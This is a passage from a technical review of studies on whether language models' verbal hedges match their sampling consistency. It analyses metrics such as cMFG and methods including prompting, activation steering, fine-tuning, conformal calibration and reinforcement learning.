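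Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that has no relation to confidence. This is correct for a model that never hedges, but other unrelated strategies score higher. If every answer has the same decisiveness *d*, the average gap is *d*²/2 + (1 − *d*)²/2, and

cMFG = 0.5 + *d*(1 − *d*).

| Wording of every answer | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 1 | 0.50 |
| "Almost certainly" | 0.9 | 0.59 |
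| "Probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| "It's a toss-up whether" | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Yona and colleagues say that a random level of decisiveness also scores 0.5. That is true if the model picks either 0 or 1 at random, but if it picks uniformly from the whole range between them, the expected score is 0.67. No strategy unrelated to confidence has an expected score above 0.75. Between 0.5 and 0.75, a higher score may mean that hedges track confidence better or just that the model hedges more, so researchers also need the correlation between decisiveness and consistency.

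### Results with and without a request to hedge

Yona and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, on questions about obscure people and works and on questions from search engine users. When asked only for a full answer in at most one sentence, none of the models hedged, although they sometimes gave conflicting answers to the same question. The models' scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57.

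An instruction to hedge uncertain answers raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on the obscure questions but to 0.59 on the search questions. Adding four examples of suitable answers brought those scores back down to 0.53 and 0.54. GPT-4 did best with the examples, at 0.63 on the obscure questions. Both models would have done better by writing "probably" in every answer. Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against consistency for two of the best combinations of model and instructions, and found only a weak correlation. The models hedged some claims they always repeated and flatly asserted others they often contradicted.

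Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions, including factual questions, mathematics, science and questions with no answer. When not asked to hedge, the models often wrote with a decisiveness near 1 even when they were very uncertain, and their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Using the best of four requests to hedge for each set of questions raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. The wording of the request made little difference. Across the sets of questions, average decisiveness was reliably correlated with average consistency for only two of the 16 models.

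A model that never hedges should score about 0.5, yet without a request to hedge, Tulu3 8B scored 0.14 on one set of science questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini both scored 0.00 on a set about hallucinations. Gani and colleagues point out that some of the ten confidence groups are often empty or nearly so, which makes cMFG unstable or dependent on how researchers treat the empty groups. An easy set of questions, for example, may leave the low-confidence groups empty. Averages below 0.5 are therefore weak evidence that a model did worse than it would have by never hedging.

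Liu and colleagues obtained repeated answers with beam search, which may also distort the scores. Beam search normally looks for the most probable answers instead of sampling at random, so an answer with a probability of 0.9 and another with a probability of 0.01 could count equally among the 20.

### Prompts that raise the score

Liu and colleagues tried twelve more elaborate prompting strategies, such as giving examples, assigning the model a persona and promising a reward for faithful answers. These improved a model's average score by at most 0.08. They then told each model that it was good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave it examples of hedging language. They call this approach metacognitive, after the psychological term for awareness of one's own thinking. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote ten versions of the prompt, and nearly all worked about equally well.

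The table gives the scores on questions about obscure people and works. A range means that the prompts by GPT-4o and Claude had different averages.

| Model | Simple request to hedge | Prompt with hedging language only | Full metacognitive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
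| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

At least half of each model's improvement came without telling the model anything about its self-awareness, as we would expect if much of the gain came from hedging more often. Even the best score, 0.75, is no higher than a model could get by giving every answer a decisiveness of 0.5. Some of the gain may still come from better-placed hedges, but we can't establish this from the scores.

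In a separate comparison, people preferred answers from metacognitive prompts to answers from a simple request 83% of the time. This shows that the hedged answers seemed more helpful or reliable to readers, who couldn't see how consistently the model repeated each claim.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Gani and colleagues split this working into steps and compared the decisiveness of each step with the model's confidence in it. They tested seven models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on problems of varying difficulty in mathematics, science, law and multi-step reasoning. For some comparisons they also used ordinary models with the same architecture.

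The study measured the model's confidence in three ways. The first, sampling consistency, was how often the new text agreed with the original step when the model continued ten times from the same point. The second used the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. The third combined token probabilities with the model's internal activations and carried over some uncertainty from earlier steps.

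These measures gave very different results for the same text. Across a model's full working, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the token-probability measure but only 0.10 with sampling consistency. Which of two models seemed more faithful also depended on the measure. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did better than QwQ-32B on two measures but worse on sampling consistency.

The higher correlation may reflect wording more than belief. Token probabilities depend on how predictable the text is, and a sentence that starts with "Wait, maybe" can continue in many ways. The measure also has no upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divided it by 8 and capped the result at 1. Dividing by 10 instead would have changed nearly every gap between decisiveness and confidence, but it would have affected the correlation much less because the correlation uses only the order of the scores.

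The faithfulness scores in this study aren't comparable with cMFG, because Gani and colleagues averaged only over the confidence range that each model used. This avoids empty groups but raises the baseline. A model whose confidence always lies between 0.7 and 1 would score about 0.85 without ever hedging. Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary model, hardly hedged on competition mathematics, but its measured confidence was also high, so it scored 0.91 on the activation-based measure. The two reasoning models averaged between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the measure.

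To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions trained on long worked solutions. On graduate-level science questions, this training reduced Qwen2.5 7B's average decisiveness from 0.96 to 0.58 and its faithfulness score from 0.88 to 0.64, while its activation-based confidence rose from 0.91 to 0.93. The trained model expressed more hesitation and corrected itself more often without becoming less confident by this measure.

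The size of the fall may partly reflect the unit of analysis, since Gani and colleagues scored the decisiveness of whole steps rather than separate claims. A step such as "Wait, let me check that" sounds hesitant but contains no claim about the problem, so it is unclear how confident it should sound. Their results describe the tone of the working and may not apply to the hedges in final answers.

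Metacognitive prompts left the faithfulness of the reasoning models almost unchanged, although accuracy improved. Yona and colleagues (2026) cite other studies in which reasoning models expressed confidence better than ordinary models did. Both findings can be right, because at least one of those studies, by Yoon and colleagues, concerned calibration. A model's stated confidence can predict whether its answers are correct even when the tone of its reasoning is a poor guide to its confidence in each step.

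### Whether models use hedges in their own way

The studies discussed so far interpret a model's hedges as people would. But a model could also use hedges consistently with meanings of its own. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether models do this.

Liu and Cohan define a phrase's marker internal confidence as the average sampling consistency of the sentences in which a model uses it, calculated separately for each model and each set of questions. If a model writes "probably" in four sentences with consistencies of 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the phrase has a marker internal confidence of 0.75. The calculation uses no human ratings. They also treat the absence of a hedge as a phrase, so unhedged sentences have their own average.

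Liu and Cohan studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to give short answers and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. Another model extracted the hedges, and in a check of 300 samples it found every hedge and was right about 97% of the phrases it identified. Liu and Cohan discarded sentences with several hedges, as well as phrases that occurred fewer than ten times. The main patterns stayed the same when they raised the minimum to 100.

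To see whether a phrase's average is stable, they calculated it on one part of a dataset and used it to predict the consistency of sentences with that phrase in another part. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11, but it rose to 0.26 when the phrase's average came from a different dataset. The error rose for all 13 models, from a range of 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset to a range of 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets.

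They also ranked the phrases by their averages and checked whether the ranking was the same from one dataset to the next. A rank agreement of 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. At first sight the models did well, but most of the agreement disappeared when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences:

| Model | Error within datasets | Error across datasets | Rank agreement | Rank agreement, hedges only |
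|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

A small example explains the fall. Suppose a model uses only "probably" and "perhaps", and its unhedged sentences always have the highest consistency. If the two hedges rank below them in random order, the rank agreement between two datasets is 1 half the time and 0.5 the other half, so it averages 0.75. Such a model separates hedged claims from unhedged ones but does not consistently distinguish between the two hedges. Qwen3 32B seems close to this case, while the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B is an exception.

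The averages for different phrases were also close together. Liu and Cohan divided the standard deviation of the averages within a dataset by their mean, and got between 0.08 and 0.29 for every model. If a model's ratio is 0.17 and its phrases average 0.8, the standard deviation is only about 0.14. By contrast, the consistency of individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. Larger models tended to have smaller errors, but their phrases differed less in confidence. Their averages still formed several distinct clusters, so these models may have a few broad levels of confidence without a separate meaning for each phrase.

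Liu and Cohan also tried a metacognitive prompt on four of the models, and it brought the phrases' averages closer together in each. The relative spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.17 to 0.12 for Qwen3 32B. Prompts of this kind raise cMFG, but they seem to make the choice of hedge less informative about the model's consistency.

### What an average can show if a phrase permits a range

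On a constraint theory, "probably" permits many credences, so the average credence behind it depends on which ones occur. Suppose a model writes "probably" whenever its consistency is at least 0.5 and below 0.95. In an easy dataset, 80% of these sentences have a consistency of 0.9 and 20% have 0.6, for an average of 0.84. In a hard dataset the shares are reversed and the average is 0.66. Predicting each sentence's consistency from its own dataset's average gives a mean error of about 0.10, and using the other dataset's average gives about 0.20. These errors match the figures for Qwen3 4B, even though the imaginary model always follows the same rule.

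Liu and Cohan's results suggest that this happens to some extent. For most models, a phrase's average confidence was higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.63 for GPT-5. They take this as a sign that the confidence behind a phrase depends on context. But even if a model used a phrase for the same range of confidence on every dataset, easier questions would raise the average. A large error across datasets therefore doesn't show that a model changes what it means by a phrase.

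A small error within a dataset is just as hard to interpret. If a model picked its hedges at random, and 90% of its sentences had a consistency of 1 and the rest had 0.4, every phrase would average about 0.94 and the prediction error would be 0.11, the same as GPT-5's. The error would be small because most sentences have the same consistency, even though the hedges don't help predict it.

The loss of rank agreement is better evidence against the models. If a model used "almost certainly" only for consistencies above 0.9 and "probably" only for those from 0.5 to 0.9, "almost certainly" would have the higher average in every dataset, however hard the questions were. Hedges with overlapping ranges could swap ranks between datasets, and synonyms would have no fixed order, so a rank agreement somewhat below 1 would be unsurprising. Qwen3 32B's value of 0.27 suggests that its hedges have few stable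 differences in range.

Average consistency can't show whether a model ever breaks a constraint. Two sentences with consistencies of 1 and 0.5 average 0.75, and so do three with 1 and one with 0. If "probably" requires a credence above one half, using it in the sentence with a consistency of 0 clearly violates that constraint. To detect such cases, researchers would have to report how often a model uses each phrase at each level of confidence.

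### Fitting hedges to correct answers

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, also assign each model its own number for each phrase, but they derive the numbers from whether its answers are correct. Their method, VOCAL, starts with answers for which the model had to express uncertainty in words. It gives each phrase *i* a number *c*ᵢ, and the confidence *c* of an answer is the average over its phrases. It then adjusts the numbers to minimise the average of

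−*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*),

where *z* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If each answer contains just one phrase, the best number for that phrase is the share of its answers that are correct.

For GPT-4o on science questions, some of the fitted numbers are far from the human averages that Duan and colleagues compiled:

| Phrase | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Human average |
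|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o expresses a confidence of 0.68 when it writes "almost certain", but VOCAL's fit uses no measure of the model's confidence. Suppose a model writes "very likely" in 20 answers, gives the same answers whenever the questions are repeated, and gets eight of them right. VOCAL gives the phrase 0.4, while its marker internal confidence is 1. The 0.4 reflects how often the model is right, so comparing it with the human value of 0.85 tests calibration. Faithfulness depends on whether the wording matches the model's consistency, and by that standard "very likely" is slightly too weak for these answers.

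VOCAL's fitted numbers are more useful than the human averages for deciding whether to rely on an answer, because they better predicted which answers were correct. On school mathematics problems, the human averages did worse than chance at separating GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones, scoring 0.41 where guessing gives 0.5. The fitted numbers scored about 0.6, which is still weak.

Some of the fitted numbers look unreliable. Duan and colleagues fitted them to 300 questions per dataset, and a value of exactly 0 for "likely" may come from a few wrong answers. To stabilise the numbers for rare phrases, they pull the numbers for similar phrases towards each other, but by default they measure similarity by shared three-part sequences, presumably of letters, since the phrases are so short. If so, "likely" counts as very similar to "unlikely" and completely different from "probable".

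The human averages also show how much a faithfulness score can depend on the value assigned to a hedge. In 2024, Yona and colleagues gave their judge 0.8 as an example score for "I think", whereas Duan and colleagues' average for people is 0.63. A claim with that hedge and a consistency of 0.8 would score 1 using the first value and 0.83 using the second.

### Hedges that nobody asked for

Researchers asked for most of the hedges in these studies, and such requests can change the claim a model makes as well as its wording. In one of Yona and colleagues' examples, a model that wasn't asked to hedge wrote that Harold Pinter was the screenwriter of *The Dress*. When it was asked to hedge and given a few examples, it wrote that the screenwriter was "probably" Alex van Warmerdam, who did write the film.

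In the same study, asking models to hedge also raised the share of questions they declined from about 1% to 10%. Yona and colleagues had to leave these cases out of the scores, because an answer that makes no claim can't be scored for decisiveness or consistency. But the questions a model declines are probably among those where it is least certain, so the scores with and without a request cover slightly different questions.

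The tests that did not ask models to express uncertainty are closer to ordinary use, especially those that used questions from search users. They suggest that, on short factual questions, the main problem with models from 2024 and early 2025 was that they hardly hedged. But even these tests differ from most chatbot conversations. Yona and colleagues asked for answers of at most one sentence, which left little room for qualifications, and chose questions with a single correct answer.

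Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a rental contract usually gets a longer answer that mixes facts, advice and predictions. Some of its hedges may be there out of politeness or because the user left out important details. If the model writes "You may want to see a doctor", it isn't obvious which claim the judge should extract or which other answers would contradict it. Researchers could study such hedges by replaying real conversations up to the model's answer and sampling new answers from there. They would need the same version of the model and any hidden instructions it had, since a change in either could alter both the hedges and how consistent the answers are.

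## Interventions: steering and training models to match words to confidence

When a model's hedges correlate only weakly with its sampling consistency, researchers can learn more about why by changing one and checking whether the other changes too. If they can make the model sound less certain while its answers stay much the same, then its hedging isn't determined by its uncertainty alone, and they may be able to adjust the hedging until it matches the uncertainty.

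### A direction for sounding uncertain

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched the activations of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for a linear feature that controls how uncertain their answers sound. They asked the models to answer trivia questions and express any uncertainty, and a judge model scored how uncertain each answer sounded. They call this score verbal uncertainty, and it amounts to one minus decisiveness.

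They then grouped the questions whose answers sounded most uncertain and those whose answers sounded least uncertain. At each layer of the model, they averaged each group's activations at the end of the question and subtracted the certain group's average from the uncertain group's. In a toy model with two activations, averages of (3, 1) for the uncertain group and (1, 1) for the certain group would give a difference of (2, 0). This difference is a direction, and researchers can steer a model by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes.

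Adding the direction made the answers sound less certain, and subtracting it did the opposite. A direction computed from one set of questions also worked on two other sets. One direction is therefore enough to change how uncertain the answers sound, though others might have the same effect.

To measure the uncertainty behind the words, Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated

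semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is each group's share of the answers. The entropy is 0 if all the answers agree, 0.33 if nine out of ten do, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings.

Semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty had an average correlation of only about 0.3 in the three small models, and 0.60 in Llama 3.1 70B. Refusals explain some of the mismatch, because a model that always answers "I don't know" sounds very uncertain but has an entropy of 0. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43% of the questions about obscure people and works, and its correlation on them was 0.05. But Mistral 7B refused only 6% of the questions from search engine users and still had a correlation of 0.24.

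Ji and colleagues then steered answers according to the size of the mismatch. They trained a detector that used both kinds of uncertainty to flag likely errors. For each flagged answer, they set the steering strength to the semantic entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, minus the verbal uncertainty, up to a maximum. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.1 would give a strength of 0.7 if the maximum allowed it. They left an answer alone if it already sounded more uncertain than its entropy warranted, so the method can add hedges but can't remove unnecessary ones. The table gives averages over three sets of questions, before and after steering.

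| Model | Confident errors | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

Steering reduced confident errors by about 30% on average, and the models lost few correct answers. But many of the confident errors became refusals rather than hedged answers. Mistral 7B's rate of confident errors fell by 17.8 percentage points, and hedged errors account for only 6.3 of those points. The steering direction seems to cover everything from a slight hedge to "I don't know", so these results don't show that steering can make a model use "probably" and "almost certainly" at the right levels of confidence.

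Some of the improvement also came from perturbing the model, regardless of direction. On one set of trivia questions, steering Llama 3.1 8B in a random direction reduced confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, nearly as low as the 19.0% that Ji and colleagues reached with their direction. Their direction did much better on the search questions, where the rate of confident errors was 26.2%, compared with 35.2% for a random direction.

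Researchers can steer the numbers a model states as well as its hedges. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked models how confident they were of answering a question correctly, without having them answer it. On trivia questions, steering moved Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence from 48% down to 18% or up to 88%. The steering didn't change the model's answers because it gave them in a separate run. When a model gave its answer and confidence in the same run, the same steering made its answers less accurate.

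Miao and Ungar also trained one probe to predict the model's stated confidence and another to predict how often it answered a question correctly. The probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, which Miao and Ungar interpret as a sign that the model represents the two quantities separately. This is suggestive, but the quantities could still be correlated, because activations along perpendicular directions can rise together from one question to the next.

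### Training on the model's own agreement

Steering requires access to a model's activations every time it answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, instead train the model to hedge by itself. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each of several thousand questions.
2. Calculate each answer's sampling consistency from the other nine.
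3. Add the phrase that a fixed table assigns to that consistency.
4. Fine-tune the model on the hedged answers, which means continuing its training on them.

Suppose eight of ten answers name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, one names Quentin Tarantino and one names somebody else. Each Fincher answer agrees with seven of the other nine (0.78), so it becomes "It is quite likely that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*." The Tarantino answer agrees with none, so it becomes "It is impossible that Quentin Tarantino directed *Fight Club*." The model then trains on all ten rewritten answers.

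Eikema and colleagues based the table on averages that Vogel and colleagues compiled from human studies. The last column below shows how often a 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, after training, used each phrase when answering 932 questions about obscure people and works.

| Sampling consistency | Phrase | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | Impossible | 33.9% |
| 0.1–0.2 | Almost impossible | 20.3% |
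| 0.2–0.3 | Unlikely | 3.0% |
| 0.3–0.4 | Somewhat doubtful | 15.9% |
| 0.4–0.55 | Possible | 7.2% |
| 0.55–0.7 | Likely | 6.4% |
| 0.7–0.8 | Quite likely | 3.0% |
| 0.8–0.9 | Very likely | 7.5% |
| 0.9–1 | Certain | 1.8% |

The model therefore called its own answer impossible or almost impossible more than half the time. The table sets "impossible" at the human average of 7%, so a claim with a consistency of 0.08 counts as impossible. Calling an answer "unlikely" is more defensible but still odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model said it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. This fits a credence of 0.25, but a person would more naturally offer Elsley as a guess.

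FUT worked well by the usual measure. Its better version, in which a second model weaves the phrase into the sentence, raised the cMFG scores of two OLMo2 models from 0.52 and 0.53 to 0.78 and 0.79. Wording unrelated to confidence can score at most 0.75, so these models' hedges seem to carry some information about their consistency. The third model, Tülu3 8B, reached only 0.71, the score for writing "probably" every time. The larger OLMo2 model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of trivia questions.

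The answers themselves changed little. Eikema and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question before and after training, grouped them by meaning, and compared the shares. The shares differed about as much as they did between two samples from the model before training. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, though the test counted any answer containing the right name as correct, even one that called it impossible. In a later comparison by other researchers, FUT left Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at 31% but reduced Qwen3 8B's from 55% to 38%.

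The table also gives each phrase a single band. A model trained this way learns that "likely" means 0.55 to 0.7, so using the word at 0.95 confidence counts as an error, even though the sentence would still be true on the constraint view. Eikema and colleagues tried a second table, with "good chance" in place of "quite likely" and "definite" in place of "certain", and updated the examples in the judge's instructions to match. The model scored slightly higher, at 0.80. The training therefore teaches whatever meanings the table assigns, and scores from a judge that follows the same table can't show whether human readers would understand the phrases that way.

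### Making the claim less specific

A speaker who isn't sure of the exact date can give just the year. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) has models make less specific claims like this instead of hedging. It treats a claim as a set of possible worlds, as most theories of meaning do, so a less specific claim is a larger set. The model still states the claim without a hedge, so nobody has to decide what "probably" means.

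They illustrate the method with the question of when Brexit happened. Suppose that 45 of 100 sampled answers give 2020, 35 give 2016 and 20 give 2019. The method starts with the most common answer and adds others in order of similarity, so it adds 2019 before 2016 although 2016 is more common. A second model then writes a claim that covers the chosen answers and excludes the rest:

| Answers covered | Claim | Share of samples |
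|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Brexit happened in 2020. | 45% |
| 2020, 2019 | Brexit happened in 2019 or 2020. | 65% |
| 2020, 2019, 2016 | Brexit happened between 2016 and 2020. | 100% |

If a claim has to cover at least 60% of the samples, the model gives the second claim. This method keeps decisiveness at 1 and changes the claim until the model's answers rarely contradict it, whereas a hedge lowers decisiveness to match the model's consistency. As the claim changes, the gap between decisiveness and consistency falls from 0.55 to 0.35 and then to 0.

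Jiang and colleagues use questions with known answers to find a required share that will, with high probability, keep the error rate on similar new questions below a chosen limit. On two sets of questions, the accuracy on new questions was within the predicted range. The guarantee covers calibration, not faithfulness, and holds only on average. If all 100 answers give the same wrong date, the model still asserts that date without qualification.

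A broader claim also discards information. Someone who hears "between 2016 and 2020" instead of "probably 2020" doesn't learn that 2020 was the most common answer. Some broader claims are useless. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims at different levels of confidence. At one level, it changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994". At the next, it wrote that he was born on a day that isn't a common birthdate.

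### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* applies this to numbers first and words second. The model writes a confidence score after each sentence, and the reward depends mainly on how closely the scores match its sampling consistency. It also gets rewards for correct answers, calibration and format. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then replaces the scores with hedges from a table based on human ratings. (*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also rewrites finished answers, but treats each phrase as a distribution over probabilities.)

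The method, RLMF, adds a reward for self-knowledge. The model predicts what share of its scores are close to the measured consistency, and the researchers calculate

*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

When an answer is more faithful than average, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*. If three of four scores are close and the model predicts 0.75, the multiplier is 2. If it predicts 0.25, the multiplier is still 1.75.

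The researchers trained models on 2,000 questions about obscure people and works and tested them on ten datasets. The table gives average scores on a revised version of cMFG, which corrects for confidence levels that a model rarely uses.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| FUT | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, numbers | 0.77 | 0.51 |
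| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| RLMF, rewritten with hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With MetaFaith prompts but no such training, the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61. In the abstract, the researchers claim that RLMF improves on ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63%. The 63% is for Qwen3 8B, which did worse with ordinary reinforcement learning than with no training. The improvement for Llama 3.1 8B was 9%. RLMF also gives faithfulness more weight than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the multiplier is usually close to 2. The main comparison can't separate the effect of this extra weight from that of the self-predictions.

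Unlike FUT, RLMF isn't designed to keep the model's answers unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 31% to 41%, which is a welcome gain but makes the results harder to interpret. The scores could match consistency better because the model learned to report its consistency or because training changed how consistently it answers. Gemini chooses the hedges, so the results for verbal hedges don't show that the trained model itself can use "probably" faithfully.

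### A credence or a learned table?

To succeed at these tasks, a model has to learn more than a table. The FUT table converts 0.78 into "quite likely", but the trained model doesn't receive the 0.78 when it answers a new question. It has to predict how often it would repeat its answer, and the table only determines which word it uses for that prediction.

The prediction could still come from a rule of thumb, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, instead of the model's own state. To test this, researchers could train a second model to predict the first one's consistency from the questions alone. If the second model did equally well, the first might not be using any information that only it has.

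Transfer to new tasks is evidence that a model hasn't just learned a rule of thumb, but only if the rule would fail on those tasks. FUT's success on other trivia questions is weak evidence, because rare names are a useful cue in those too. RLMF's success is stronger evidence, because after training on questions about people and works, both models scored above 0.8 on competition mathematics, where rare names are no help. But a model could still learn a different rule, such as that long or unusual problems are hard.

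A more demanding test would keep the question the same and change what the model knows. Researchers could teach a model the director of one obscure film, then check whether it stops hedging about that film but still hedges about others. A model that hedges because the name is rare would keep hedging about that film.

Models may compute their confidence before they are asked for it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering a model's activations just after its answer, before it processed the request for a rating, changed the confidence it later stated. Steering at the next token had no such effect. The stated confidence also didn't merely reflect token probabilities. These results suggest that the model stores information about its confidence along with the answer, and training could teach it to express that information in words.

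For the stored state to be a credence in Keeling and Street's sense, it would also have to influence what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that confidence has this influence. Yona and colleagues want models to use their uncertainty to decide when to look something up and how much to trust what they find. Researchers could check whether training a model to hedge also changes these decisions. If a model wrote "unlikely" for one answer and "certain" for another but was equally ready to act on both without checking, it would have learned to describe its consistency but not to use it when deciding whether to check.

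## Set-valued measurement: where single numbers fail

Suppose a model writes "It will probably rain" on both Monday and Tuesday, but its elicited credence in rain is 0.95 on Monday and 0.45 on Tuesday. If a researcher scores "probably" as 0.70, the gap is 0.25 on both days, so both forecasts have a faithfulness of 0.75. But if "probably" means any credence above 0.5, only Monday's forecast satisfies the constraint. Someone who relies on the forecasts and cancels picnics when rain is more likely than not would cancel on both days, though the model's credence supports cancelling only on Monday.

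### Saying too much and saying too little

Monday's forecast still conveys less than it could. The model's credence was 0.95, so it could have written "It will almost certainly rain", and listeners may infer from the weaker word that the model was less confident. Tuesday's forecast, by contrast, conveys more than the model's credence supports.

A researcher can measure the two faults separately. The size of a violation is the distance from the model's credence to the range the sentence permits. A forecast is weaker than it could be if the credence also satisfies a stronger phrase. In the table, the only phrases available are "might" (a credence above 0), "probably" (above 0.5) and "almost certainly" (above 0.9).

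| Credence behind "It will probably rain" | Faithfulness | Size of violation | Stronger phrase available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | No |

Neither measure is enough alone. A model that wrote "It might rain" every day would almost never violate a constraint, and one that wrote "It will almost certainly rain" every day would never pass over a stronger phrase. A model does best on the two together by using the strongest phrase that its credence satisfies, which at 0.45 is "might". Keeping the measures separate also lets a researcher weigh them differently. For example, overstating how likely a mushroom is to be edible is much worse than understating it.

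### Four problems and their remedies

A single number can go wrong on either side of the comparison, the word's or the model's, and the remedy depends on the cause.

| Why a single number fails | What would help |
|---|---|
| The phrase permits many credences | Replacing the phrase's number with a constraint |
| Listeners interpret the phrase differently | Reporting how many listeners would accept it |
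| The elicited credence has sampling error | Collecting more answers |
| The model has no determinate credence | Representing its state by a credal set |

A constraint with one threshold doesn't account for disagreement between listeners. Suppose half of them take "probably" to require a credence above 0.5, and the other half a credence above 0.75. A model that says "probably" with a credence of 0.7 violates the constraint as the second group understands it. Using the average threshold of 0.625 would miss this violation, since 0.7 exceeds the average.

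Sampling error affects the model's side. If 14 of 20 repeated answers agree with a claim, the sampling consistency is 0.70, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the underlying rate, runs from about 0.48 to 0.85. This result therefore doesn't quite establish that the rate is above one half. If 140 of 200 answers agreed, the interval would narrow to about 0.63 to 0.76.

More answers don't help if the model's credence is indeterminate. *Vague Credence* (Lyon, 2015) compares such a credence to a cloud, which has no precise boundary, so even a perfect instrument couldn't measure a precise mass for it. Repeated sampling can't reveal this indeterminacy, because the share of matching answers settles on one precise rate as the number of answers grows, whether or not the model's credence is precise.

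Choices between bets could reveal more. With the urn of thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion, many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". For a bettor with precise credences, the first preference makes sense only if red is more likely than blue, and the second only if blue is more likely than red. No single probability measure fits both choices, so the pattern can't be explained by people having precise credences that they report inaccurately, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Katie Steele. A rival explanation is that people suspect whoever offers a bet of having rigged it. The test is weaker still for language models, since they have nothing at stake.

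### When only some members satisfy the constraint

Suppose Ann does have an indeterminate credence, and the measures in her credal set give rain probabilities from 0.4 to 0.8. Some of them satisfy "It will probably rain" and others don't. There are at least three rules for deciding whether Ann satisfies it:

| Range of credences in rain | All members must satisfy it | Some member must satisfy it | Three verdicts |
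|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Satisfied |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | No | Yes | Indeterminate |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | No | No | Violated |

The "all members" rule fits the idea, which Lyon quotes from Bas van Fraassen, that a person's vague degrees of belief are what the members of the set have in common. It also handles "and" well, because if every member satisfies each of two sentences, every member satisfies both. But the rule is so strict that a set from 0.49 to 0.99 fails a threshold of one half, although nearly the whole range is above it. It also gives an odd result for complete ignorance. If Ann's credences in rain run from 0 to 1, one member gives rain a probability of 0, so Ann can't even say "It might rain".

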